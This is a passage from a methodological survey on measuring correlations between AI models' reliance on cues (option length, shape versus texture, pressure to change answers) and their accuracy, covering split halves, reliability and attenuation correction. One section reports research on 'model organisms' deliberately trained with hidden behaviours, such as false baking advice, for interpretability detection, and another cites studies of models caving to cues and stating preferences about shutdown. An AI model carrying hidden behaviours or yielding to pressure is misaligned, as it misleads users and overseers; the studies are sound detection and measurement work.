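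The substitution improved the right name's score relative to the repeated name's in all four models tested. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name's score to improve relative to an unrelated third name's, the interval included zero in two of the four models. Testing the heads on the prompts used to find them would have made an improvement nearly certain, because the heads were selected for improving the score on those prompts.

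Dahiya and Blondin also picked the head that did most to suppress the repeated name at the end of training and followed the same head back through earlier checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name when performance was worst, 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end. A head chosen at the end of training will tend to look strongest there, just as a head chosen on a base model will tend to look strong in that model. They got more convincing evidence by copying the head's final weights into the early checkpoint, which closed 35% of the gap in preference between the early and final model, and 68% and 41% in two larger models.

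*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested the smallest GPT-2 on continuing a repeated sequence of words. Huang used 100 sequences to find the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and another 100 to test them. Removing these heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical in the two sets (rank correlation 0.97), so selecting heads on the first set had not exaggerated the result much.

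Even when heads pass a test on new prompts, researchers can still be wrong about what those heads do. Huang compared how much removing the five heads damaged copying and simple addition, and found that they were not clearly specialised for copying (p = 0.078 in the main run and 0.274 in a larger one). Huang also found that an existing program for removing heads removed them too late in the calculation, after the model had mixed their outputs. None of the five heads that ranked as most important under this program were among the correct five. Splitting the prompts into two sets wouldn't expose such a mistake, because the same faulty program would run on both.

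Choosing heads carefully does not make attention a measure of reliance either. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed models one letter at a time and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. They chose the heads using separate conversations. The last few letters had far more influence than the rest when models answered directly, but every position had nearly equal influence when models reasoned first. In both cases, attention at the moment of answering stayed on the ends of the sequence. The models that reasoned had gone back over the letters and written down counts before answering, so attention at the final step did not reflect most of how they used the evidence.

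Gupta and colleagues chose heads using three types of cue and tested them on a fourth. The heads undid 60% to 98% of the caving that the fourth type caused, compared with an average of 1% to 6% for random sets of heads. The same questions appeared with every cue type, so this is good evidence that different cues share a mechanism, but weaker evidence that the heads would work equally well on new questions.

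### Only the questions a model gets right

Because the caving rate counts only questions that a model answers correctly without the cue, stronger models face a harder test.

Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and two models respond to cues in the same way. When either model has the right answer, the cue makes it change its answer on 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. When either has a wrong answer, it picks the cued option 60% of the time with the cue and a third of the time without. The weaker model answers 80 easy and 20 hard questions correctly. The stronger model answers those same questions correctly, plus 10 more easy and 50 more hard ones.

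| Score | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the cue | 50% | 80% |
| Caving on the questions it answered correctly | 18% | 27.5% |
| Caving on the questions both answered correctly | 18% | 18% |
| Cued option chosen, all questions | 39% | 34% |
| Rise in choices of the cued option, all questions | 22 points | 27 points |

The ordinary caving rate makes the stronger model look more easily swayed only because more of its right answers are to hard questions. Across many such models, caving would correlate positively with accuracy. Testing on new questions would not remove this correlation, since the stronger models would again get more of the hard ones right.

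Lucky guesses have the opposite effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who divide neurons by their activity before a treatment. Neurons that started low seem to rise afterwards and those that started high seem to fall, although the treatment has no overall effect. Counting only the questions a model got right selects in a similar way. If a model knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, a fifth of its right answers are lucky guesses. If rewording makes it guess again on those questions, it will choose the cued option on about 5% of the questions counted, even if the cue does nothing. For a model that knows a tenth of the answers, the figure is about 17%. Adding a neutral sentence in place of the cue would show how large this effect is.

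### Matched questions and fixed sets

The usual remedy is to compare two models only on questions both answered correctly. This gives the right result in the example. Gupta and colleagues also used it to study whether post-training makes models give in to pressure more, but it was not enough.

Post-trained models are trained to read prompts in a chat format, which marks who is speaking. Base models are not, and four of the six that Gupta and colleagues tested answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in that format. Both kinds of model can read plain text. The results below are on matched questions for the four pairs where post-training seemed to increase caving in chat format, with the number of questions in brackets.

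| Model | Chat format: base, post-trained | Plain text: base, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0%, 62% (37) | 70%, 62% (93) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2%, 37% (51) | 71%, 25% (207) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0%, 48% (40) | 75%, 58% (173) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19%, 77% (31) | 33%, 43% (142) |

In plain text, the apparent increase reversed in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and disappeared in Gemma-2-2B, where the difference could be due to chance. Only OLMo-2-7B still caved more after post-training. Its increase was much smaller, and it was not significant when the researchers scored the text the model wrote instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

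Matching failed in chat format because a right answer there may be weak evidence that the model knows the answer. For instance, a base model that always answers A is right whenever A is correct, and it never caves on those questions because no cue can change its answer. Even when two models both understand the format, one may know an answer that the other guessed. Gupta and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its original answer partly predicts whether it will cave, and matching on correctness does not control for confidence.

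Matching works best for similar models. When Gupta and colleagues compared successive stages of post-training at the 7B to 32B sizes, most comparisons had over 200 questions that both checkpoints had answered correctly. Matching is much less suitable for thirty models of varied ability, because the only questions that all thirty answer correctly are likely to be very easy, and matching each pair separately gives every pair a different test. The researcher could instead sort questions by difficulty, using other models' answers, then calculate the caving rate at each level and weight the levels equally for every model. In the example above, this gives 30% for both models.

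A fixed set avoids the selection by counting every question, whether or not the model answers it correctly. But the score then includes wrong answers that the cue did not cause, and subtracting the results without the cue can reverse the order of the models, as in the invented example. The order also reversed when Gupta and colleagues tested the Llama-3.1-8B base model in plain text and a fine-tuned version in chat format on 383 cued prompts. The base model chose the cued option on 83% of prompts and the fine-tuned model on 68%, but the cue raised the average probability of that option by 31 points in the base model and 47 in the fine-tuned one. Both scores are meaningful, so researchers should state which one they mean by reliance before correlating it with accuracy.

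A fixed set is neutral only if nobody used the models' answers to assemble it. In several experiments, Gupta and colleagues used prompts on which a post-trained model had caved. On one such set, the Llama base model chose the cued option on 22% of prompts, and on 69% when eight ordinary chat exchanges came before the question. They repeated the experiment on the 383 prompts, which they had fixed before running any model, and the share rose from 23% to 62%.

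## Scoring reliance and accuracy on separate random halves

When accuracy and reliance come from different questions, a question that a model happens to have seen during training can affect only one of the two scores. A researcher can arrange this without writing new questions:

1. Divide the 400 questions at random into two halves of 200, using the same division for all thirty models.
2. Score reliance on the first half and accuracy on the second, and correlate the two scores across models.
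3. Swap the halves, correlate again, and average the two correlations.
4. Repeat with a few hundred new random divisions and average the results.

The researcher should use the same split for every model, because separate splits would give some models easier halves than others and add noise. Related questions, such as several about one passage, should go into the same half. If the researcher chooses an attention head by looking at the model's answers, those answers should come only from the reliance half.

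Technology companies use the same method to find a quick measurement that predicts a slower one. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) describes 262 experiments on customers, each split into two random halves. The paper estimates the effect on the quick measurement from one half and the effect on the slower one from the other, so their sampling errors are independent. It credits Coey and Cunningham with splitting 226 Facebook experiments in a similar way in 2019.

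### Intervals and the number of models

Repeating the split makes the result depend less on one random division, but it adds no data. The spread of the correlations over several hundred splits is therefore not a margin of error.

To estimate a 95% interval, the researcher can draw thirty models with replacement from the original thirty, run the whole procedure on them, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate interval for other models of the same kind tested on these questions. If several models come from one family, it is safer to draw whole families, because models in the same family are not independent.

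To generalize to other questions, the researcher also has to resample the questions. Splitting them first and then resampling within each half keeps all copies of a question in the same half. Drawing questions with replacement before splitting can put copies of one question in opposite halves, which brings back the shared error.

The number of models usually limits precision more than the number of questions. Suppose a study measures both scores perfectly and finds a correlation of 0.5 across thirty models. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73, and adding questions would not narrow it. With three hundred models, it would run from 0.41 to 0.58.

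### Keeping all the items

Halving the test makes both scores noisier, which weakens the measured correlation between them. With the spreads used earlier (three points for the true scores, 45 for the residuals) and a true correlation of 0.5, two halves of 50 questions give an expected correlation of about 0.09. Halves of 500 questions give about 0.34.

The researcher can avoid some of this loss by keeping all the questions and subtracting the shared error, as described earlier. For M models and n questions, the calculation is

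residual covariance = sum of (accuracy residual × reliance residual) / [(M − 1)(n − 1)]

corrected covariance = observed covariance − residual covariance / n.

This gives exactly the same number as averaging the covariance between halves over every possible equal split. Each pair of different questions lands in opposite halves equally often, and a question never lands opposite itself. So the splits waste no information about the covariance. The loss comes from dividing by the standard deviations of scores based on only half the questions. Dividing the corrected covariance by the standard deviations of the full-length scores gives a correlation closer to the true one:

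| Questions in total | Same questions for both scores, residual correlation −0.5 | Separate halves | All questions, shared error subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The true correlation is 0.5 in every case. Splitting matters most for short tests, where it prevents the measured correlation from having the wrong sign, but the correlation that remains is too small to detect with thirty models.

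Splitting the test items works even for a score such as the shape-bias fraction, since the researcher can compute any score on half the items. Subtraction doesn't work directly for that fraction because it is a ratio of two counts.

A third option is to fit one statistical model to the accuracy and reliance results together. It gives each AI model a true accuracy and a true reliance, gives each question an effect on both, and estimates the correlation between the true scores directly. It can use incomplete data and include the uncertainty about noise in the final interval. But standard item response models assume that an AI model's results are independent once its ability and the question's difficulty are known, whereas here the two results for one question remain related. Unless the researcher includes a correlation between the residuals, the shared error is counted as part of the true correlation.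 With thirty AI models, the estimate may also depend heavily on assumptions about how true scores are distributed. Subtraction is easier to check, so a joint model is mainly worth using when many answers are missing.

### Measuring reliability with split halves

Random halves can also show how much noise each score contains. If the researcher scores accuracy on both halves and correlates the two sets of results across models, the correlation estimates the reliability of a half-length test. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of the full test:

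full-test reliability = 2r / (1 + r),

where r is the correlation between halves. In the example with 400 questions, r is 0.47 and the full test has a reliability of 0.64. For Spearman's correction, the reliabilities must match the length of the test. The correlation of 0.24 came from half-length scores, so the right divisor is 0.47, which recovers the true value of 0.5. Dividing by 0.64 would give only 0.37.

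Recent evaluations use split halves to check whether noise can explain a weak correlation. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares six ways to score the novelty and diversity of creative writing. The six scores agree only moderately, but each has a reliability of at least 0.984, so they must be measuring somewhat different things.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses reliability to set a limit on how well a language model could predict survey results. It splits the human respondents into random halves 1,000 times. For differences between ideological groups across 21 questions, the two halves correlate at 0.35, while one model's predictions correlate with a half at 0.47. The model can do better than the other half because its predictions contain no sampling noise. A perfect prediction would correlate with a half at about √0.35, or 0.59.

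Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) scores AI judges by an angle computed from their ratings. On three tasks, the judges' rankings on the two halves of the items correlated at 0.96, 0.97 and 0.74. On another dataset, the correlation was about zero. The 40 judges' angles on that dataset had a standard deviation of only 1.6 degrees, while the interval for a single judge was 6.3 degrees wide. No correction could recover a useful correlation from such scores.

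### When the correction fails

Spearman's formula works when the reliabilities are known, but in practice researchers have to estimate them, and an estimate can be close to zero or even negative by chance. Li and Ni demonstrated this problem using the two difficulty scores described earlier, early prediction error and fluctuation during training. They correlated the scores separately within each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, using about 500 images per class and two training runs. The corrected correlation was above one in absolute value in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

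These correlations and reliabilities came from the same two runs. Li and Ni proved that using separate runs does not solve the problem. Even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from different seeds and both estimated reliabilities are positive, the corrected value has infinite mean squared error.

This happens because the squared correction is proportional to one over the estimated reliability. Suppose the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere just above zero. It falls between 0.001 and 0.01 a tenth as often as between 0.01 and 0.1, but the squared correction is then ten times as large. Each smaller range therefore adds the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many such ranges, so the average is infinite.

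In a large study with reliable scores, an estimate near zero is so improbable that the infinite average doesn't matter in practice. The problem matters when there are few units and the scores are noisy. In a comparison of models, the units are the models, so a benchmark with thousands of questions doesn't help much if only twenty models were tested on it and they barely differ.

Li and Ni propose a rule that corrects a correlation only if both scores are clearly reliable:

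1. Measure each unit several times and compare how much the units' averages differ with how much the repeated measurements of one unit differ.
2. Test whether each score's reliability is distinguishable from zero, at a significance level of 0.1. If either score fails, report the uncorrected correlation and state that there was no correction.
3. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability. If the noise varies strongly with the size of the score, calculate a second bound by resampling units, and keep the larger one.
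4. If the correlation uses a different number of measurements than the reliabilities do, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
5. Divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut off any result beyond −1 or +1.

The correction uses the upper bounds so that it stays small. With 50 units and three measurements each, it multiplies the correlation by at most 2.12.

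They tested the rule in simulations with a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.2 for both scores. With 500 units, its mean squared error was 0.048, compared with 0.105 for the uncorrected correlation. With 50 units, the rule left the correlation uncorrected in 87% of runs, and its error was 0.12, the same as with no correction. Spearman's formula had an error of 0.52 at that sample size, even with impossible values cut back to one. An estimator that removes the noise from the covariance and both variances, much like the subtraction method above, had an error of 0.31.

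The rule performs worse when the true correlation is strong. At a true correlation of 0.8, still with 50 units, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for a method that chooses a minimum reliability by simulation. For thirty models with noisy scores, the rule will usually return the attenuated correlation unchanged. That correlation is still useful if the researcher reports the reliabilities with it, because readers can then see that a real link may exist even if the correlation is near zero.

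When applying the rule to halves of a benchmark, the researcher should first subtract each half's average and adjust the significance test accordingly. If one half is harder, every model scores lower on it, and the basic calculation counts that difference as noise.

### When the units are items

A researcher may want to know whether the questions on which a model relies most on length are also the ones it gets wrong. This correlation requires both a reliance score and an accuracy score for each question, so the questions can't be split into halves. The two scores have to come from separate measurements of the same questions.

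For scores that vary with the training seed, Li and Ni used four training runs. They took the early prediction error of all 50,000 images from one run and the fluctuation from another, and estimated the reliability of both scores from the remaining two. Applying their rule to the observed correlation of 0.64 gave the corrected value of 0.88 reported earlier. With so many images, the reliability estimates were precise enough for the correction to be safe.

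Most researchers can't retrain a language model, but they can ask it the same question several times. A model that always picks its highest-scoring option would repeat its answer, so the researcher has to change the wording or the order of the options each time. Li and Ni asked 15 models the ARC-Easy questions in 32 versions of the prompt. When they measured each question's difficulty from a single version, the reliability was at most 0.65 for every model. Averaging all 32 versions raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance. A researcher could then measure reliance on half of the versions and accuracy on the other half.

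If the model samples its answers at random, repeated runs are enough. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points on any of four benchmarks, but its accuracy on some individual questions changed a lot. To test whether these were the questions on which the model had been uncertain, the team used 20 answers to each question without the extra words and 20 with them. Across 1,690 questions, the model's initial uncertainty correlated at 0.66 with the squared change in accuracy.

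Both scores used the same 20 initial answers. Using separate answers for the uncertainty score would fix that, but uncertain questions would still change more by chance. Even if the extra words have no effect, accuracy typically changes by about 16 points between two sets of 20 answers for a question with 50% accuracy, and by about 7 points for a question with 95% accuracy.

To solve both problems, Zhang and colleagues estimated uncertainty from a third of the initial answers. They split the remaining initial answers into two groups, split the answers given after the extra words in the same way, and calculated the change separately for each pair of groups. On average, the product of the two changes equals the squared change without the contribution from noise. The correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.21. Some of the fall is ordinary attenuation, because each group contains fewer answers. Given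 the reliabilities, even a perfect link would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. Uncertain questions do seem to be more easily disturbed by the extra words, but the original correlation was much too high as a measure of how well uncertainty predicts this.

### What random halves leave in place

Two random halves of a benchmark are alike in almost every way, so splitting can't remove a correlation between reliance and accuracy that would exist on a very long test. Splitting doesn't change the floor at chance accuracy or the bound on agreement. Both halves also have about the same share of questions whose longest option is right, so any correlation due to that share remains.

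The halves also use the same prompt format, so a high correlation between them can't show how much reliance scores depend on that format. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, studied models' apparent preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, and asked about each in five formats, including a forced choice and a request for an exchange rate. Of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the format. A model's ranking of the outcomes had a reliability of 0.348 across formats, and Hung estimates that raising this to 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Reliance scores may depend less on the format than stated preferences do, but testing this would require scoring reliance in more than one format.

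General capability is the most important source of correlation that splitting does not remove. A larger or better-trained model usually answers more questions correctly, and it may also rely less on the length of the options when guessing. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.8 with accuracy and at −0.7 with reliance on length, and nothing else connects the two. Accuracy and reliance will then correlate at −0.56, close to the −0.6 in the length study, however many separate questions are used to measure them.

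Adjusting for each model's score on other benchmarks helps, but those benchmarks measure capability imperfectly. If they have a combined reliability of 0.8, a correlation of about −0.21 remains in this example. The adjustment can also remove some of the effect that the researcher wants to measure, if relying on length lowers accuracy on every multiple-choice test and therefore lowers the other benchmark scores too.

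### Hidden behaviours and general ability

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives a good example of a common cause. Model organisms are language models that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden behaviour, to test whether interpretability tools find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 19 versions of a small OLMo 2 model, each with one of three odd habits, such as giving false advice about baking cakes or bringing up submarines in military conversations.

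They tried to detect the habits with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Each version's score was the probability the lens gave to words related to its habit. After they adjusted for differences between the three habits, this score correlated at +0.76 with accuracy on MMLU and at +0.61 with performance on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The benchmarks and the lens used different items, so shared questions cannot explain these correlations.

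The training method probably explains most of them. Nine versions learned their habit through preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, while the other ten learned to reproduce example conversations or documents. A version from the first group outranked one from the second about 90% of the time on each benchmark and 96% of the time on the lens score.

The five versions with the submarine habit show this most clearly. The three with preference training kept at least 99.5% of the original model's MMLU score and had lens scores between 0.69 and 0.87 thousandths. The other two kept 97.8% and 92.1%, but both had a lens score of 0.16 thousandths. The lens score therefore varied greatly with the training method, but not with the MMLU difference between those two. Five models are very few, but general ability does not easily explain this pattern.

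In a second set of 80 model organisms, the hidden behaviour was a rule for deciding whether to buy a car. AI agents tried to work out each rule from ten of the model's decisions plus the output of an interpretability tool. The agents succeeded more often on more capable organisms (correlations between 0.26 and 0.42). But the same was true of an agent that saw only the ten decisions. That agent never interacted with the model, and the decisions all followed the rule, so the model's general ability could not have affected the agent's success.

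Wang and colleagues attributed the link to the complexity of the rules. Simpler rules were easier to work out, and teaching them to a model did less damage to its other abilities. After they adjusted for how well a rule based on a single property of the car could imitate the full rule, the correlations with capability fell close to zero.

The agent without a tool is a useful control, and the length study could include a similar one. For each of the 300 questions whose longest option is wrong, the researcher could choose another wrong option at random, before seeing any answers, and count how often each model picks it. Weaker models will pick it more often because they pick wrong options more often in general. If this count correlates with accuracy as strongly as the count for the longest option does, the correlation of −0.6 is not evidence that length matters.

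Wang and colleagues also used preference training to retrain the 80 models with the same rules, and compared the changes in each model. A rule's complexity stays the same before and after retraining, so it can't explain a link between changes. Improvements in MMLU and MT-Bench scores were still associated with better logit lens results. Together with two measures of how natural the model's outputs were, they accounted for a quarter of the variance in how much the lens results improved. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different models, but retraining also changed many other things about the models, and no single measure correlated significantly after correction for multiple tests.

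### Copies of one model

Another way to hold general capability nearly constant is to compare copies of one model that differ only in their random seed. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) did this in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, using separate data for the two scores. They trained small networks to classify collections of 250 items, for instance by whether a collection of handwritten digits contained a 3. They knew which items mattered, so they measured explanation quality as the probability that an important item received more attention than an unimportant one.

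One study trained 100 copies of each of five network designs on nine tasks, then compared accuracy on validation data with explanation quality on test data. The average rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.03 to 0.12 on seven tasks and was 0.50 and 0.65 on the other two.

The correlations near zero are hard to interpret because Haab and colleagues recorded a zero for tasks on which every copy was perfectly accurate, where no correlation can be calculated. Their comparison of the most accurate copies doesn't have this problem. Among the most accurate tenth of copies of a single design, explanation quality differed by as much as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, so choosing the most accurate copy did not guarantee a good explanation.

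## Test sets in which the feature predicts the right answer

In the length study, the longest option is right on 100 of the 400 questions. If the question writers had added careful qualifications to the right answers, the longest option might be right on 280. Models that favour long options would then score higher without having changed. Cue validity is the share of items on which a cue points to the right answer, so it is 0.25 in the first version of the test and 0.7 in the second. Scoring reliance and accuracy on separate random halves of the test doesn't remove the effect of cue validity.

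### When following a cue raises accuracy

Suppose a model follows the cue on a share q of the items and answers the others with accuracy s. If the cue is right equally often whether or not the model follows it, then

accuracy = qv + (1 − q)s,

where v is the cue validity. With s = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Cue validity | Accuracy if the model follows the cue on 20% of items | Accuracy if it follows the cue on 60% |
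|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 62% |

Following the cue raises a model's accuracy when the cue's validity is higher than the accuracy of the answers it replaces. A cue with a validity of 0.7 helps a model that would otherwise get 50% of the questions right, and harms one that would get 90% right.

To see what this does to a correlation, suppose the thirty models follow length on 20% of questions on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their accuracy on the other questions averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and is unrelated to how often they follow length. On a very long test, the results would be:

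| Cue validity | Average accuracy | Correlation between following length and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.76 |
| 0.25 | 65% | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 70% | −0.36 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | +0.36 |

Cue validity could therefore account for the whole correlation of −0.6 in the length study. If it does, then relying on length lowers the models' accuracy on this test, which wouldn't follow if the correlation came from shared noise or shared arithmetic. But it wouldn't mean that relying on length makes models less accurate in general, because the same thirty models would show no correlation on a test with a cue validity of 0.75.

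To look for this effect, the researcher can calculate accuracy separately on the 100 questions whose longest option is right and on the 300 where it is wrong. Models that rely on length should do better on the 100 and worse on the 300. A positive correlation between reliance and accuracy on the 100 questions would be good evidence of the effect, since the correlation would be negative if the models that rely on length were just weaker in general. But thirty models are too few to be sure of finding it, because the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.36 would run from about 0 to 0.64.

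### Length matters most when a model doesn't know the answer

The formula assumes that a model follows the cue as often on questions it would otherwise get right as on those it would get wrong. Suppose the model uses length only when it would otherwise guess at random. Random guesses on a four-option test are right 25% of the time, so following length doesn't change its expected accuracy at a cue validity of 0.25 and raises it at any higher value.

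Real models seem to be somewhere in between. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, lengthening the right option reduced Qwen2.5 1.5B's errors on MMLU by 72%, while lengthening a wrong one reduced its right answers by 40%. The figures for GPT-4o were 30% and 2%. These are net changes, but the first figure was larger than the second for all seven models, so length mainly affected questions that the models would have missed.

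How much a model relies on length varies between tests. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy was 53 points higher when the right option was lengthened than when a wrong one was. The difference was 21 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that were easier for it. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that blurring the photographs made image models favour long options more. A score from a hard test may therefore overstate how much a model relies on length on an easy one.

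### The same models in a different order

A researcher who has measured a model's accuracy with the cue right and with the cue wrong can drop the assumption about when the model follows it. On a test that mixes the two kinds of item at random,

accuracy = v × accuracy with the cue right + (1 − v) × accuracy with the cue wrong.

In Zhao and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5 72B scores 94.1% when the right option is lengthened and 75.6% when a wrong one is. GPT-4o scores 89.7% and 83.3%. On a test with both kinds of item, GPT-4o would therefore score higher than Qwen2.5 72B if the long option were right less than about 64% of the time, and lower if the long option were right more often.

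Atabuzzaman and colleagues' results show a complete reversal. The table gives accuracy on bird photographs when the answer options described the birds without naming the species.

| Model | All options long | All options short | Right option short, wrong ones long | Right option long, wrong ones short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 66.0% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
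| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |

Of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the least affected by which options are long. It is the most accurate when length is misleading and the least accurate when length is helpful, even though both test sets use the same birds.

If a test mixed the last two columns with a cue validity of 0.25, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score about 61%, ahead of GPT-4o at 57% and o4-mini at 56%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes last when all options have the same length. A test on which length predicts the right answer no better than chance is therefore not neutral, because models that follow length still lose points.

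However, the long descriptions also mention more features of the bird, which makes a right option easier to recognise. Lengthening the three wrong options did not lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy when the right option was short. Some of its gain from a long right option may therefore come from the extra information. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by instructing GPT-4o to lengthen options without adding hints. They checked 100 of the rewritten questions by hand and found a problem in one.

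### A perfect model that picks long options

A feature that predicts the right answer can also distort the reliance score. Suppose the longest option is right on 70% of questions. A model that ignores length and answers every question correctly will still pick the longest option 70% of the time. If the researcher measures reliance by how often a model picks the longest option, this model will seem to rely heavily on length.

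The same score rises with accuracy across models that all ignore length. If a model's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it picks the longest option on a share

vs + (1 − v)(1 − s)/3

of the questions, where s is its accuracy. With a cue validity of 0.7, a model that is 40% accurate picks the longest option 34% of the time, and one that is 90% accurate picks it 64% of the time. Because the relation is a straight line, the score would correlate perfectly with accuracy even though no model used length. Only at a cue validity of 0.25 is the share the same for every model.

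If we count only the questions whose longest option is wrong, the perfect model scores zero. That score is correct for this test, but the model might still follow length on harder questions. The count also needs the earlier comparison with another wrong option.

A better method is to lengthen a randomly chosen option on each question, without adding information, and compare how often the model picks an option with and without the added length. The random choice makes the added length independent of the right answer. The perfect model again gets zero, as does any weaker model whose choices don't depend on length. The researcher would still need questions that are hard for the perfect model to find out whether it ever uses length.

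### Brunswik's lens model

Psychologists have long separated how informative a cue is from how much a person uses it. Egon Brunswik (1903–1955) compared cues to a lens through which people judge things they can't observe directly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who estimates the heights of skyscrapers from the number of floors and the heights of nearby buildings. A cue's ecological validity is how well it indicates the true height, and cue utilisation is how much weight the tourist gives it. Achievement is how closely the estimates match the true heights.

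Cue validity, as used for test sets, corresponds to ecological validity. Feature reliance corresponds to cue utilisation, and accuracy to achievement. The lens model equation connects them for judgements on a numerical scale:

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)].

Achievement is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. To calculate the other terms, a researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the truth from the cues and another that predicts the judgements from the same cues. Rₑ is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the truth, and Rₛ is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the judgements. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it is high if the person weights the cues in the way that best predicts the truth. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors.

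With a single cue, G can only be 1 or −1. Suppose a judge's estimates correlate at 0.5 with the cue and depend on nothing else related to the truth. Without any change in the judge's behavior, achievement is 0.4 when the cue correlates at 0.8 with the truth, 0.05 when it correlates at 0.1, and negative when it correlates negatively.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes a study in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their judgements and how long the patients lived was almost exactly zero. That figure alone doesn't show whether the pathologists used the wrong features of the slides or the features predicted survival poorly. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth) reviews roughly five decades of such research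 and finds that, on average, judgements correlated fairly highly with outcomes.

In human studies C is usually small, averaging 0.08 according to Kaufmann and colleagues, which suggests that the chosen cues cover most of the relevant information. If length were the only cue in the equation for a language model, C would be large for any capable model, because nearly all of the model's knowledge of the subject would be in the C term. In the equation, achievement depends on both the judge and the environment, so a correlation between reliance and accuracy is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the cue validity.

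### Images whose shape and texture disagree

In ordinary photographs, shape and texture often indicate the same answer. A model that recognises a cat may have used either its outline or its fur. The cue-conflict images described earlier separate the two cues by combining one object's shape with another's texture. If shape defines the right answer, texture has a cue validity of zero on these images.

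Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known set in 2019. They used style-transfer software, which keeps the layout of one picture and replaces its surface with patterns from another. They combined 160 pictures that supplied shapes with 48 that supplied textures, all from 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

Researchers still use such images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) made a conflict version of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. Standard vision models mostly classified the images by texture, while models trained with language guidance relied more on shape.

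Each category has only three texture pictures, so the number of conflict images overstates how much independent information the set contains. A model that doesn't recognise one picture of elephant skin may miss the texture in every image made from it. The same problem arises with several questions about one passage.

### Forty-eight versions of one model

Gavrikov and Keuper's study is the best-known attempt to relate shape bias to accuracy while holding the architecture constant. They found that shape bias correlated negatively with accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also examined several other differences between models and people, including reliance on low or high spatial frequencies (roughly, broad forms or fine detail). They tested the 48 models on damaged photographs, on drawings and other renditions, and on images altered to mislead the models. No single bias explained performance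 on all of these tests.

The relation between shape bias and performance depended on the test. Among models trained on images altered to mislead them (adversarial training), those with a shape bias of about 0.5 did best on renditions and on new misleading images. On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell as shape bias rose.

Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias on conflict images and accuracy on other images, so the two have no test items in common, and accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't enter the calculation of shape bias. For their frequency scores, they filtered the ImageNet validation photographs and divided accuracy on the filtered versions by accuracy on the originals. Accuracy on the originals also counts towards the performance they compare with these scores, so the scores and the performance share both test items and an accuracy measurement.

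They did not test whether this overlap affected the correlations, but judging by their figures, it probably did not inflate them much. With 50,000 photographs, an accuracy of 76% has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, while the models range from 54.5% to 80.3%, so shared sampling error is negligible. Dividing by accuracy lowers the score of accurate models, which would weaken the positive correlation they found between the high-frequency score and accuracy. The division might also have hidden a positive correlation for the low-frequency score, which had no clear relation to most of the tests.

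The negative correlation between shape bias and accuracy could also reflect adversarial training, even if the two were measured on separate images. Fifteen of the 48 models form a series that differs almost only in the strength of this training. As the strength increases, shape bias rises from 0.21 to about 0.7 and accuracy falls from 75.8% to about 55%, almost without exception. Because the strength of training changes both, these models would produce a strong negative correlation even if shape bias had no effect on accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper note that this group is unusually uniform, and they don't claim to have shown a causal link.

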